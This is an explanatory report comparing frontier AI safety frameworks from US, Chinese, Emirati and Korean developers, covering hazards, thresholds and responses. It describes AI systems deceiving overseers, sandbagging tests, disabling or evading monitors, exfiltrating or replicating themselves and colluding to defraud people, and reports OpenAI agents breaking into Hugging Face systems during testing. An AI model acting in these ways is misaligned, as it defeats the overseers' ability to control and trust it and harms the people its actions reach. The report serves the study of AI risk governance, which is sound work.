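# Which hazards frontier AI safety frameworks cover in China, the Gulf, South Korea and the United States

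## The documents compared and the hazards they name

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which severe harms it watches for in its most capable models, how it will recognise that a model can cause them, and what it will do then. "Frontier" models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. The documents may be titled policies, frameworks or risk assessments, but most have the same structure.

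The frameworks leave out most of what people ordinarily complain about in AI. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four features of the hazards that frameworks suit best: the model adds danger beyond what existing tools allow, the harm would be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to that harm, and it could happen too fast to prevent or reverse. Developers deal with other problems elsewhere. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, covers them in its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

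OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how a framework connects a hazard, a threshold and a response. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a Critical threshold for cyber offence, which a model meets if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded from expert-led tests against a hardened browser and operating system that Astra met this threshold. In response, the company delayed parts of Astra's development, trained it to refuse more attack requests, added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Two days later it released the model, repeating the Critical rating in its *Safety overview* (2026). The threshold allowed release on a condition, and OpenAI itself judged whether it had met that condition.

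### From one policy to twenty signatories

Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023, according to the changelog in the current edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, had introduced the idea earlier that year. OpenAI published a beta version of its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first version on 17 May 2024, according to its *Frontier Safety* page.

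Four days later, at the AI Seoul Summit, which the British and South Korean governments co-hosted, sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories undertook to publish a safety framework, to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. Four more companies had joined by 7 February 2025, three days before a follow-up summit in Paris. MLex (2025) noted that signatories were expected to share their work before that summit.

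Eleven of the twenty signatories are American. Three are Chinese: Zhipu, which was among the first sixteen, and MiniMax and 01.AI, which joined in 2025. Two are from the United Arab Emirates, the technology group G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. No other Gulf state has a signatory, so the comparison covers only the Emirates in that region. Two are South Korean, the internet company Naver and Samsung Electronics. The remaining two are Cohere of Canada and Mistral of France. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three of the best-known Chinese developers, are not signatories.

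Not all signatories have published a framework. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have: nine American companies, Cohere, G42 and Naver. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists the three Chinese signatories and the Technology Innovation Institute as not yet having published one, and Samsung as having a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

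### What kind of documents these are

The American, Emirati and Korean texts are company policies. Each developer writes its own, judges its own compliance and can change the policy when it likes. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and has revised it eight times. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its models broke into another company's systems during testing.

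Some US developers now also publish compliance documents, which explain how the company meets a particular law or code. OpenAI (2026) issued its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to cover California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy separate from what statutes require. This distinction affects any comparison of hazards, because a company may cover a hazard in its compliance document that it does not track in its own policy.

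China's fullest text, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety. It offers guidance to developers of general-purpose models but does not commit any commercial company to anything. China also has an official document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, from its national standards committee for cybersecurity (TC260). This framework covers AI in general, not just the most capable models.

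When a US company names a hazard, it is usually committing to test its own models for it. Chinese official texts name hazards that the state wants a whole industry to attend to, and the Shanghai text names hazards that researchers recommend watching. Agreement among these documents is therefore good evidence that they share a vocabulary, but weaker evidence of common practice.

The table gives the main documents. It counts Google DeepMind as American because Google owns it, although the laboratory has its headquarters in London.

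| Developer or issuer | Country | Document | Version and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | United States | Preparedness Framework | 2, April 2025 |
| OpenAI | United States | Frontier Governance Framework (compliance document) | May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, April 2026 |
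| Meta | United States | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025, since updated |
| Microsoft | United States | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 |
| Amazon | United States | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 |
| xAI | United States | Risk Management Framework | Draft February 2025, since updated |
| NVIDIA | United States | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 |
| Magic | United States | AGI Readiness Policy | July 2024 |
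| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 |
| Naver | South Korea | AI Safety Framework | June 2024 |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | AI Safety Framework (on-device AI) | By March 2025 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | China | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | First version July 2025 |
| TC260 | China | AI Safety Governance Framework | 2.0, September 2025 |

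### Seven hazard categories

*CBRN weapons* are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the hazard is that a model helps someone develop, obtain or use one. Many developers cover only some of these weapons. Meta's 2025 framework covers chemical and biological weapons, and those of G42 and Magic cover only biological ones. Developers try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. G42, for example, is concerned about a model that could guide someone with only introductory biology experience through developing a biological weapon.

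*Cyber offence* means using a model to find weaknesses in computer systems or to attack them. The severe cases involve critical infrastructure, or attacks that used to need a skilled team.

*Autonomous replication* means that a model copies itself and obtains the resources to keep running without human help. METR describes a model that spreads across servers, manages its own deployment and earns revenue to pay for it.

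*AI research automation* means a model doing the work of AI researchers well enough to speed up AI progress. The harm would be indirect. The Frontier Model Forum is concerned that systems that improve themselves quickly would leave less time to deal with every other risk and would outpace the institutions meant to govern them.

*Loss of control* means people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Developers often frame it as misalignment, where a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. METR singles out deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well under observation while secretly pursuing conflicting aims.

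*Harmful manipulation*, which some developers call persuasion risk, is the use of a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour at a scale or in settings that lead to severe harm. The usual example is election interference.

*Content and social-stability harms* come from model outputs that contain political content a state forbids, discrimination, falsehood or incitement to public disorder. This category fits the idea of a frontier framework least well, and few American texts include anything like it. NVIDIA lists unlawful discrimination at scale among its potential frontier risks, and Cohere, whose framework centres on business customers, lists discriminatory outputs and child sexual exploitation. The Frontier Model Forum leaves most of these harms out because it holds that countries generally acknowledge the risks in frontier frameworks, whereas culture may shape how people see other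 AI risks. This is a claim by American companies about the rest of the world, and the Chinese, Emirati and Korean documents can be used to check it.

### Where the categories overlap

Developers group the same hazards under different headings. OpenAI's first framework put autonomous replication and AI research automation under "model autonomy", according to the March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Version 2 separated them. By contrast, Google DeepMind merged its misalignment and AI research sections in April 2026, as the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes. The company did so because, according to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model's ability to do machine-learning research may increase the risks from both misalignment and misuse.

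Self-replication is probably the easiest hazard to miscount because it doesn't always have its own heading. Magic gives it one, but METR lists only two headings for Naver, loss of control and misuse. A model that copied itself to avoid shutdown would presumably fall under loss of control there.

Cyber offence overlaps less obviously with loss of control. Most definitions assume a human attacker, but OpenAI's plan for Astra also covers a model that takes harmful cyber actions without any malicious user. The company had a recent example from 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The skill involved makes this cyber offence, but the cause looks much more like a failure of control. Counting headings would miss this overlap, so a fair comparison has to be based on the harms that developers describe.

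Manipulation and content harms also overlap. A false story about an election might count as manipulation because of its effect on voters, or as a content harm because it is false. A state that regulates speech has reason to care about the content harm even when nobody believes the story.

### Four degrees of coverage

Two developers can name the same hazard but cover it in very different detail. One may specify the ability that would trigger new safeguards, while the other may only list the hazard. This report therefore distinguishes four degrees of coverage.

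The firmest way to cover a hazard is to set a *threshold*, a level of model ability at which the developer calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does this for cyber offence.

A hazard is *under study* when the developer says it is researching the hazard or building tests for it but has set no threshold. OpenAI calls these hazards Research Categories and includes autonomous replication among them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI says it puts hazards in this group because it does not yet understand them well enough or lacks good ways to test for them.

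*Mention only* means that the developer names the hazard as a risk but sets no threshold for it and no programme to study it. NVIDIA's entry for persuasion and manipulation seems to belong here, because METR lists that hazard among the company's potential risks but finds no capability thresholds in the document.

The last degree, *absent*, is the hardest to establish. A summary table shows headings, and the text may still mention a hazard that has no heading. METR's table has two entries for G42, biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, but G42 calls them an initial list. A hazard may also be missing from one of a company's documents but present in another. Harmful manipulation is not one of the three tracked categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but it has its own heading in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

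These degrees measure how specific a developer is about a hazard, not how well it protects anyone, and even a threshold can be loose. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and clear authority to decide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) was harsher. It scored twelve companies' frameworks and judged many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that copied the best current practice on every point would have scored 54%, three times the median.

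## The hazards in US developers' own frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta describe their thresholds in enough detail to compare the wording. All four set thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI that automates AI research. They agree on much less beyond that. Anthropic, for example, has no threshold for cyber offence.

In the table, "no threshold" covers both hazards that a developer mentions in passing and hazards that it leaves out.

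| Hazard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Under study | Threshold | No threshold |
| Cyber offence | No threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| AI research automation | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold, under loss of control |
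| Loss of control | Threshold | Under study | Threshold, lower tier | Threshold |
| Autonomous replication | No threshold | Under study | No threshold | No threshold |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Threshold, exploratory | Fraud only, under cyber |

### Which versions are in force

In 2026, Anthropic updated its framework to version 3.4 and Google DeepMind updated its framework to version 3.1. Meta has replaced its Frontier AI Framework with a second version, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

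Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, is still the best guide to which hazards the company tracks, since no version 3 seems to have appeared by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said the company would "evolve" the framework and needed an approach that went beyond it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already under way. Six weeks later, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November statement, is arranged by stage of a model's life, from research to internal use to public release, rather than by hazard.

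In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. It was still using version 2 when Astra reached that level for cyber offence.

### How developers choose their hazards

Meta includes a hazard only if it passes four tests, which closely match the four features on the Frontier Model Forum's list. Meta uses other processes to handle harms that unfold gradually or that people can partly repair.

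OpenAI applies nearly the same tests, which it says were informed by Meta's earlier framework, and adds a requirement that it be able to measure the capability. It considers harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic sets no numerical threshold and defines catastrophic risk by examples, such as existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

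The measurability test explains several of the "under study" entries in OpenAI's column of the table.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta separate help with known weapons from help with new ones. For known weapons, a model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and deploy it. Similarly, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI prioritises biological tests and uses their results as the indicator for the whole biological and chemical category, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones.

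Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns a well-resourced team, for instance one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it lets such a team design and deploy a weapon that could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19, when the team would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

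A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold in two ways. The first, which resembles Anthropic's threshold, is by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The second is by being able to complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention once it is connected to laboratory equipment. The second route includes known and regulated biological agents, so a model that ran an automated laboratory to make an existing pathogen would be Critical for OpenAI. Under Anthropic's wording, the same model would probably fall in the row for known weapons.

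Meta's framework lists three outcomes. The first is the spread of known, medium-impact weapons to small groups with low or moderate skills. The second is the spread of high-impact weapons to skilled and well-resourced groups, who might scale up production of a known agent or upgrade a weaker one. The third is a new biological agent with significant new capabilities. The second outcome covers a case missing between Anthropic's two rows, in which the team is expert but the weapon is not new.

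Google DeepMind divides the hazard by the size of the harm instead of the novelty of the weapon. A model reaches the Critical Capability Level, its term for a main threshold, if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. A lower Tracked Capability Level covers attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe. Neither definition mentions the well-funded team of specialists that Anthropic and Meta worry about, so it is unclear where a model useful only to that team would fall.

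The developers also measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind compares against a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic compares against a world with the best AI models of 2023. The same model could show slightly less uplift on Anthropic's measure, since the 2023 models would already have given some help. None of the three uses the current internet, with its current models, as the baseline. A developer that did could argue that its model adds nothing to what its competitors already offer.

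The four developers differ more on nuclear and radiological weapons. Google DeepMind includes them in its single CBRN threshold, while Anthropic's rows and Meta's outcomes cover only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI puts them under study because the expertise needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, fissile material is hard to get, and nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. At OpenAI, at least, the difference has more to do with what the company can test than with how concerned it is.

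### Cyber offence

OpenAI sets two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems or devise and carry out new attack strategies from only a high-level goal. Astra reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

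Google DeepMind has one level, which a model reaches if it provides enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. This wording is much looser than OpenAI's and names no type of attacker, target or technique. An outsider would therefore have little basis for arguing about whether a model had met it, and less than OpenAI's description provides.

Meta's framework is the most concrete. One of its cyber scenarios is the compromise of an environment with typical security for its kind, at significantly lower cost or in less time than without frontier AI. Another is the automated discovery and exploitation of flaws in popular software that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. The third is large-scale fraud, which is unexpected in a cyber category. It includes romance and investment scams in which AI selects the victims, writes the messages,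 runs thousands of accounts and moves the money. Meta owns social networks and messaging services, where much of this fraud takes place, which may explain why it included the scenario. Other taxonomies might classify this hazard as manipulation.

Anthropic's table of threats has no row for cyberattacks, and nothing elsewhere in its policy commits it to respond when a model becomes able to help a human attacker break into a power grid. The closest provision is a general one that requires its periodic Risk Reports to cover at least the threats in the table and allows them to cover others. Cyber skill could also matter indirectly, since a misaligned model might need it for sabotage.

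Anthropic's main safety policy sets no threshold for this hazard, but that does not mean the company ignores it. Anthropic describes the policy as one part of its approach to safety and says it wants to keep it focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Still, the omission is odd, given that the same hazard led OpenAI to delay Astra, a flagship model.

### AI research automation, compared in detail

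Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks look most alike on this hazard. Each describes one threshold for replacing researchers and another for speeding up progress, but the details differ enough that one company could declare a threshold crossed when the other, with an identical model, would not.

Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to the automation of AI research.

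Google DeepMind has a separate level for each case. A model reaches the automation level if it could do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that tries to make AI more capable, at roughly comparable total cost. It reaches the acceleration level if the company's use of it in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates.

On cost, Anthropic's threshold for replacing research staff is easier to reach than Google DeepMind's, so it would give earlier warning if prices were falling. Suppose a company's research staff cost $1 billion a year and a model could do all their work for $4 billion. The model would meet Anthropic's threshold, because its cost is within a factor of five of the staff's, but not Google DeepMind's, which requires the costs to be comparable.

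Google DeepMind's threshold may, however, be narrower in scope than Anthropic's, which requires the model to replace the whole research staff. Google DeepMind's phrase "any team" could mean that the model can replace whichever team one names, which comes close to replacing them all, or that replacing a single team is enough, which would be a much lower bar. The first reading seems more natural for a level that Google DeepMind associates with potentially catastrophic consequences, but the text is ambiguous.

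The acceleration thresholds differ more. Google DeepMind does not say how much acceleration counts as substantial. Anthropic requires the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities to be double both what the company would otherwise have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations in which AI did not contribute significantly to the research.

Anthropic's own example shows how demanding a doubling is. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, and since the gains multiply, that requires an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9). A year with a 27-fold scaleup would be one and a half times as fast as normal (9 to the power of 1.5 is 27). Google DeepMind might well count that as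 substantial, but it would fall short of Anthropic's threshold.

Doubling what researchers get done also does not necessarily double progress, because ideas get harder to find and experiments still need computing power. Anthropic (2026) clarified this distinction in version 3.1, after readers pointed out that the earlier wording, about compressing two years of progress into one, could refer to either research output or progress itself.

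The two companies also require different evidence of cause. Anthropic requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and it may act on a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. Google DeepMind's wording requires that the model has already been used and that its use caused the acceleration. On a strict reading, the level would be reached only after the acceleration had happened.

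Version 3.4 considers a case in which human-led research slows, perhaps because new computing power becomes scarce, and AI assistance makes up the difference. Progress stays level, although without AI it would have fallen sharply. Anthropic says this would not cross the acceleration threshold, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. This is defensible if the worry is runaway self-improvement, which Anthropic says the threshold is meant to address. But AI could then be doing a very large share of the research without crossing that threshold, and only the replacement test could detect this.

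OpenAI sets its thresholds further apart. Its High level is a model whose effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. Its Critical level requires either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a generational improvement in models in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example of such an improvement is the step from its o1 model to o3, and its example of the faster pace is four weeks. OpenAI's highest speed threshold is therefore a fivefold increase, compared with a doubling for Anthropic, though the baselines differ. OpenAI's High level comes much earlier than either, but the only specific safeguard it triggers is tighter security.

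Meta has no separate heading for AI research automation, but treats it as one route to loss of control, in which new capabilities appear faster than the company can evaluate them. The threshold therefore depends on Meta's own testing, and the same pace of progress could count as dangerous or not depending on how fast its evaluators work. The other three developers also worry about capabilities outpacing evaluation, but none of them includes that relationship in the wording of its threshold.

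It can be hard for a developer to tell whether it has crossed one of these thresholds, because estimating either the factor of five or the doubled rate takes a lot of judgement. Google DeepMind says it may rely on information about its own research progress as well as on tests, since it does not expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into using its models for AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic also acknowledged in the changelog to version 3.4 that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

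### Loss of control

The developers use this label for quite different things. Anthropic's threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what the model can do. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where models could influence how developers train later models and the evidence developers use to judge safety. The same model could therefore meet the threshold in a research cluster but not in a consumer chatbot.

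Google DeepMind's misalignment level depends on a model's situational awareness, which is its ability to discover and use relevant facts about the setting in which it runs, and its stealth, which is its ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the level when it has enough of both that the company "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. The level is Tracked, the lower of Google DeepMind's two tiers. The company expects misalignment to reach a severe scale only at the higher levels for AI research.

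Meta adds to the usual definition of loss of control that people have no feasible way to regain control and that the system could have a significant effect on the real world. It identifies two safeguards whose failure would make many disasters possible, rather than listing the disasters themselves. One is the ability to evaluate a model before deployment, which fails if behaviour in tests no longer predicts behaviour in use. The other is the ability to monitor a model in operation, which fails if the model disables its monitors or learns to evade them. The advantage of this approach over the others is that a company can check whether its monitoring works without first imagining how a catastrophe would unfold. The disadvantage is that if Meta overlooks a control, it also misses the hazards that would follow from that control's failure. Meta says its threat modelling for loss of control is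 still at an early stage.

OpenAI divides the hazard among several Research Categories, including long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long sequence of harmful actions without human direction), sandbagging (performing differently in tests than in real use) and undermining safeguards (for example, by deceiving overseers or planting weaknesses in safety code). These categories have no thresholds. However, once a model is High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against misalignment.

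OpenAI also warned in version 2 of its framework that cyber ability could lead to loss of control. A model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy could bypass sandboxes and monitoring, and so compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. OpenAI set no threshold for autonomy, however. The break-in at Hugging Face more than a year later fits the warning fairly well.

### Autonomous replication

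Replication has little support as a separate category among the four developers. OpenAI studies it but defines it narrowly. The model must be able to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gather resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, all without using capabilities that OpenAI already tracks under other categories. A model that spread by hacking into servers would count under cyber offence. That leaves the replication category with models that rent their servers, perhaps with the proceeds of fraud.

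Anthropic once had a replication threshold but no longer does. Google DeepMind mentions the danger only in passing, noting that its security measures also protect against a model "exfiltrating itself", that is, copying its own weights to outside systems. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.

### Harmful manipulation

Only Google DeepMind has a manipulation threshold. It covers a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" over the course of interactions in high-stakes settings, where severe harm could reasonably result. This counts as a threshold among the four degrees of coverage, although the company labels the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. Google DeepMind thinks the harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself, so it recommends no security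 measures that would seriously hold back innovation.

OpenAI considered much the same hazard and left it out of its framework. It says persuasion does not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It addresses them through its rules for model behaviour, bans on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations. Google DeepMind also looks to society for much of the defence, but it includes the hazard in its framework and treats society's role as a reason to keep security measures light.

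### What a threshold commits a developer to

Developers can act differently even when they share a hazard and a threshold. Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and it is supposed to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Meta likewise deploys a High model only once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower, and it continues developing a Critical model only if the risk stays within acceptable levels.

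Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For new biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get round their safeguards or steal the model. Anthropic itself plans only to extend its existing protections to more uses and share what it learns about likely threats with policymakers. It says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone, because a developer that paused by itself might let less careful ones take the lead. Although Anthropic's thresholds are among the most precisely worded, crossing one does not automatically trigger a pause.

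The other policies also mention competitors. Google DeepMind may consider whether similarly capable models with weaker protections are already public, since its own release would then add less risk. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

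### Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and Magic

The remaining American frameworks are shorter and date from 2024 and 2025, and some developers may have revised theirs since. Microsoft's framework tracks three capabilities: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. It includes AI research under autonomy, as an example of expert work a model might complete by itself.

Amazon has thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyber offence and automated AI research. Its cyber threshold covers a model that would help a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. Its research threshold requires a model to replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models. Amazon has no lower threshold for a model that only speeds up this work, so a model would reach Amazon's research threshold later than Google DeepMind's or OpenAI's.

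NVIDIA, which mainly makes chips, also names cyber offence and CBRN weapons, but these are best classed as mention only, like its entry for persuasion. Magic, a small company that builds coding models, covers biological weapons, cyber offence, AI research and autonomous replication. It tied its full programme of dangerous-capability tests to a 50% score on LiveCodeBench, a public coding benchmark. The leading models passed that score long ago, which shows how quickly a fixed threshold can go out of date.

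### xAI's numeric limits

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a different approach in the version of its framework from August 2025. It set limits on how a finished system behaves. For malicious use, the system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, meaning requests for dangerous help that it should refuse. For loss of control, it had to give dishonest answers less than 1 time in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict what it otherwise appears to believe when someone puts pressure on it to lie.

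Outsiders can check numbers like these more easily than a phrase such as "severe scale", but the limits may not be strict enough. If a system answered 1 in 20 restricted queries at random, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Real refusals are not random, and one answer may not be enough to build anything, but the limit would not stop a persistent user. The honesty limit is even weaker, since a model that lied in 49% of the test's cases would pass. Honesty under pressure is also a rough proxy for loss of control, which depends on what a model can do and what it has access to.

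Both limits come from the 2025 text and may no longer apply. Quoting either as xAI's current policy would first require checking its latest version.

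## The hazards in Chinese laboratories' and companies' documents

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, has China's fullest list of frontier hazards. It overlaps heavily with American lists but includes some hazards that few American developers cover. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) had published no frameworks of their own by June 2026. The evidence of which hazards they cover comes mostly from shared industry commitments and from what they did when they released particular models.

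### Seven areas in four classes

The framework has four classes of risk: misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risk. Misuse requires a person with harmful aims, whereas loss of control comes from the AI system's own behaviour. Accidents are unintended failures. In a companion document for models that anyone can download, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), Tse, Galeev and colleagues give the example of a company that retrains a model on harmless data and weakens its safety training without noticing. Systemic risk arises from how AI systems interact with each other or with society.

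Also in July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory published a test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. It covers seven areas, which span every class of hazard except accidents. The table lists each hazard roughly as the laboratory described it for testing, next to the closest entry in an American company's framework.

| Area | Class | The hazard as tested | Closest American entry |
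|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Misuse | A model breaks into servers, or gets from analysing a flaw to a working attack by itself | Thresholds at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others |
| Biological and chemical risks | Misuse | A model corrects laboratory procedures or supplies hazardous knowledge | Thresholds at all the large developers |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Misuse | A model significantly shifts opinions through dialogue, especially by hidden or unfair means | Google DeepMind's exploratory threshold |
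| Strategic deception and scheming | Loss of control | A model lies under pressure, or underperforms in tests on purpose | Part of misalignment; OpenAI studies sandbagging |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Loss of control | A model seems to share its developers' aims but secretly pursues another | Misalignment, despite the name |
| Self-replication | Loss of control | A model sets up a complete working copy of itself on other machines without supervision | Under study at OpenAI; covered by Magic |
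| Collusion | Systemic risk | Several AI agents work together to defraud people | No separate entry |

### Hazards that only one side covers

Collusion is the clearest difference. In the laboratory's test, agents use impersonation and other deception to get money or sensitive information. Meta's scenario for large-scale fraud covers much the same harm but assumes a person uses AI to commit the fraud, while the laboratory focuses on cooperation among agents. That cooperation could cause harm even if each agent looked harmless when tested alone, and a threshold for what one model can do would not cover it.

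The laboratory has not solved this problem either. It gave collusion no risk rating, because the danger does not depend only on how capable a model is. Collusion is therefore more like a hazard still being studied than one with a set threshold.

The Shanghai laboratory sets a lower threshold for self-replication than OpenAI does. It considers only whether an agent can copy its weights, its code and the software it runs in to another machine without supervision. OpenAI's research category also requires the model to cause severe harm. The Shanghai definition gives earlier warning, but meeting it is weaker evidence of danger, because system administrators routinely copy software between machines.

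The hazard that the Shanghai laboratory calls "uncontrolled AI research" overlaps very little with the American thresholds for AI research automation, despite the similar headings. The laboratory describes a model that hides its real objective while developers are training it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind assess how much research a model can do and how much it speeds up progress. An honest model that did all of OpenAI's research would cross OpenAI's threshold without fitting the Shanghai description.

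None of the seven areas covers nuclear or radiological weapons, which Google DeepMind and OpenAI both include. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Meta's current framework names them as an emerging field for evaluation, along with "physical autonomy".

The seven areas also leave out discrimination and politically forbidden content, even though the state regulates such content closely. The laboratory counts "societal stability" among the things that frontier AI could threaten, but the nearest hazard on its list is persuasion. Its researchers seem to treat roughly the same hazards as frontier risks as American developers do, and to leave content to other rules.

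This gives some support to the Frontier Model Forum's view that countries recognise the same frontier risks, though less than it would if the two lists were independent. The laboratory cites Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR when it introduces the idea of frontier risk, so some of the agreement probably comes from Chinese researchers reading American policies.

### Red lines and yellow lines

The yellow line comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposes that AI safety should keep pace with AI capability, so that plotting one against the other would give a 45-degree line. Yellow lines would complement policies such as Anthropic's by giving early warning. Developers would need to run only basic tests on a model below the line, but more rigorous checks on one above it.

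In the 2025 framework, a red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to it. Assessors place a model in one of three zones. Developers can release a green-zone model routinely, with continued monitoring. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Developers should suspend deployment, development or both for a red-zone model until they have reduced the risk enough.

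Most American thresholds describe an ability rather than an outcome. OpenAI's High and Critical levels, for instance, are two degrees of the same kind of skill. Meta's framework is the closest American equivalent, because it also starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the scenarios that could produce them. Starting from outcomes keeps attention on the harm, but tests measure what a model can do, so someone still has to judge whether a given test score means the outcome is close.

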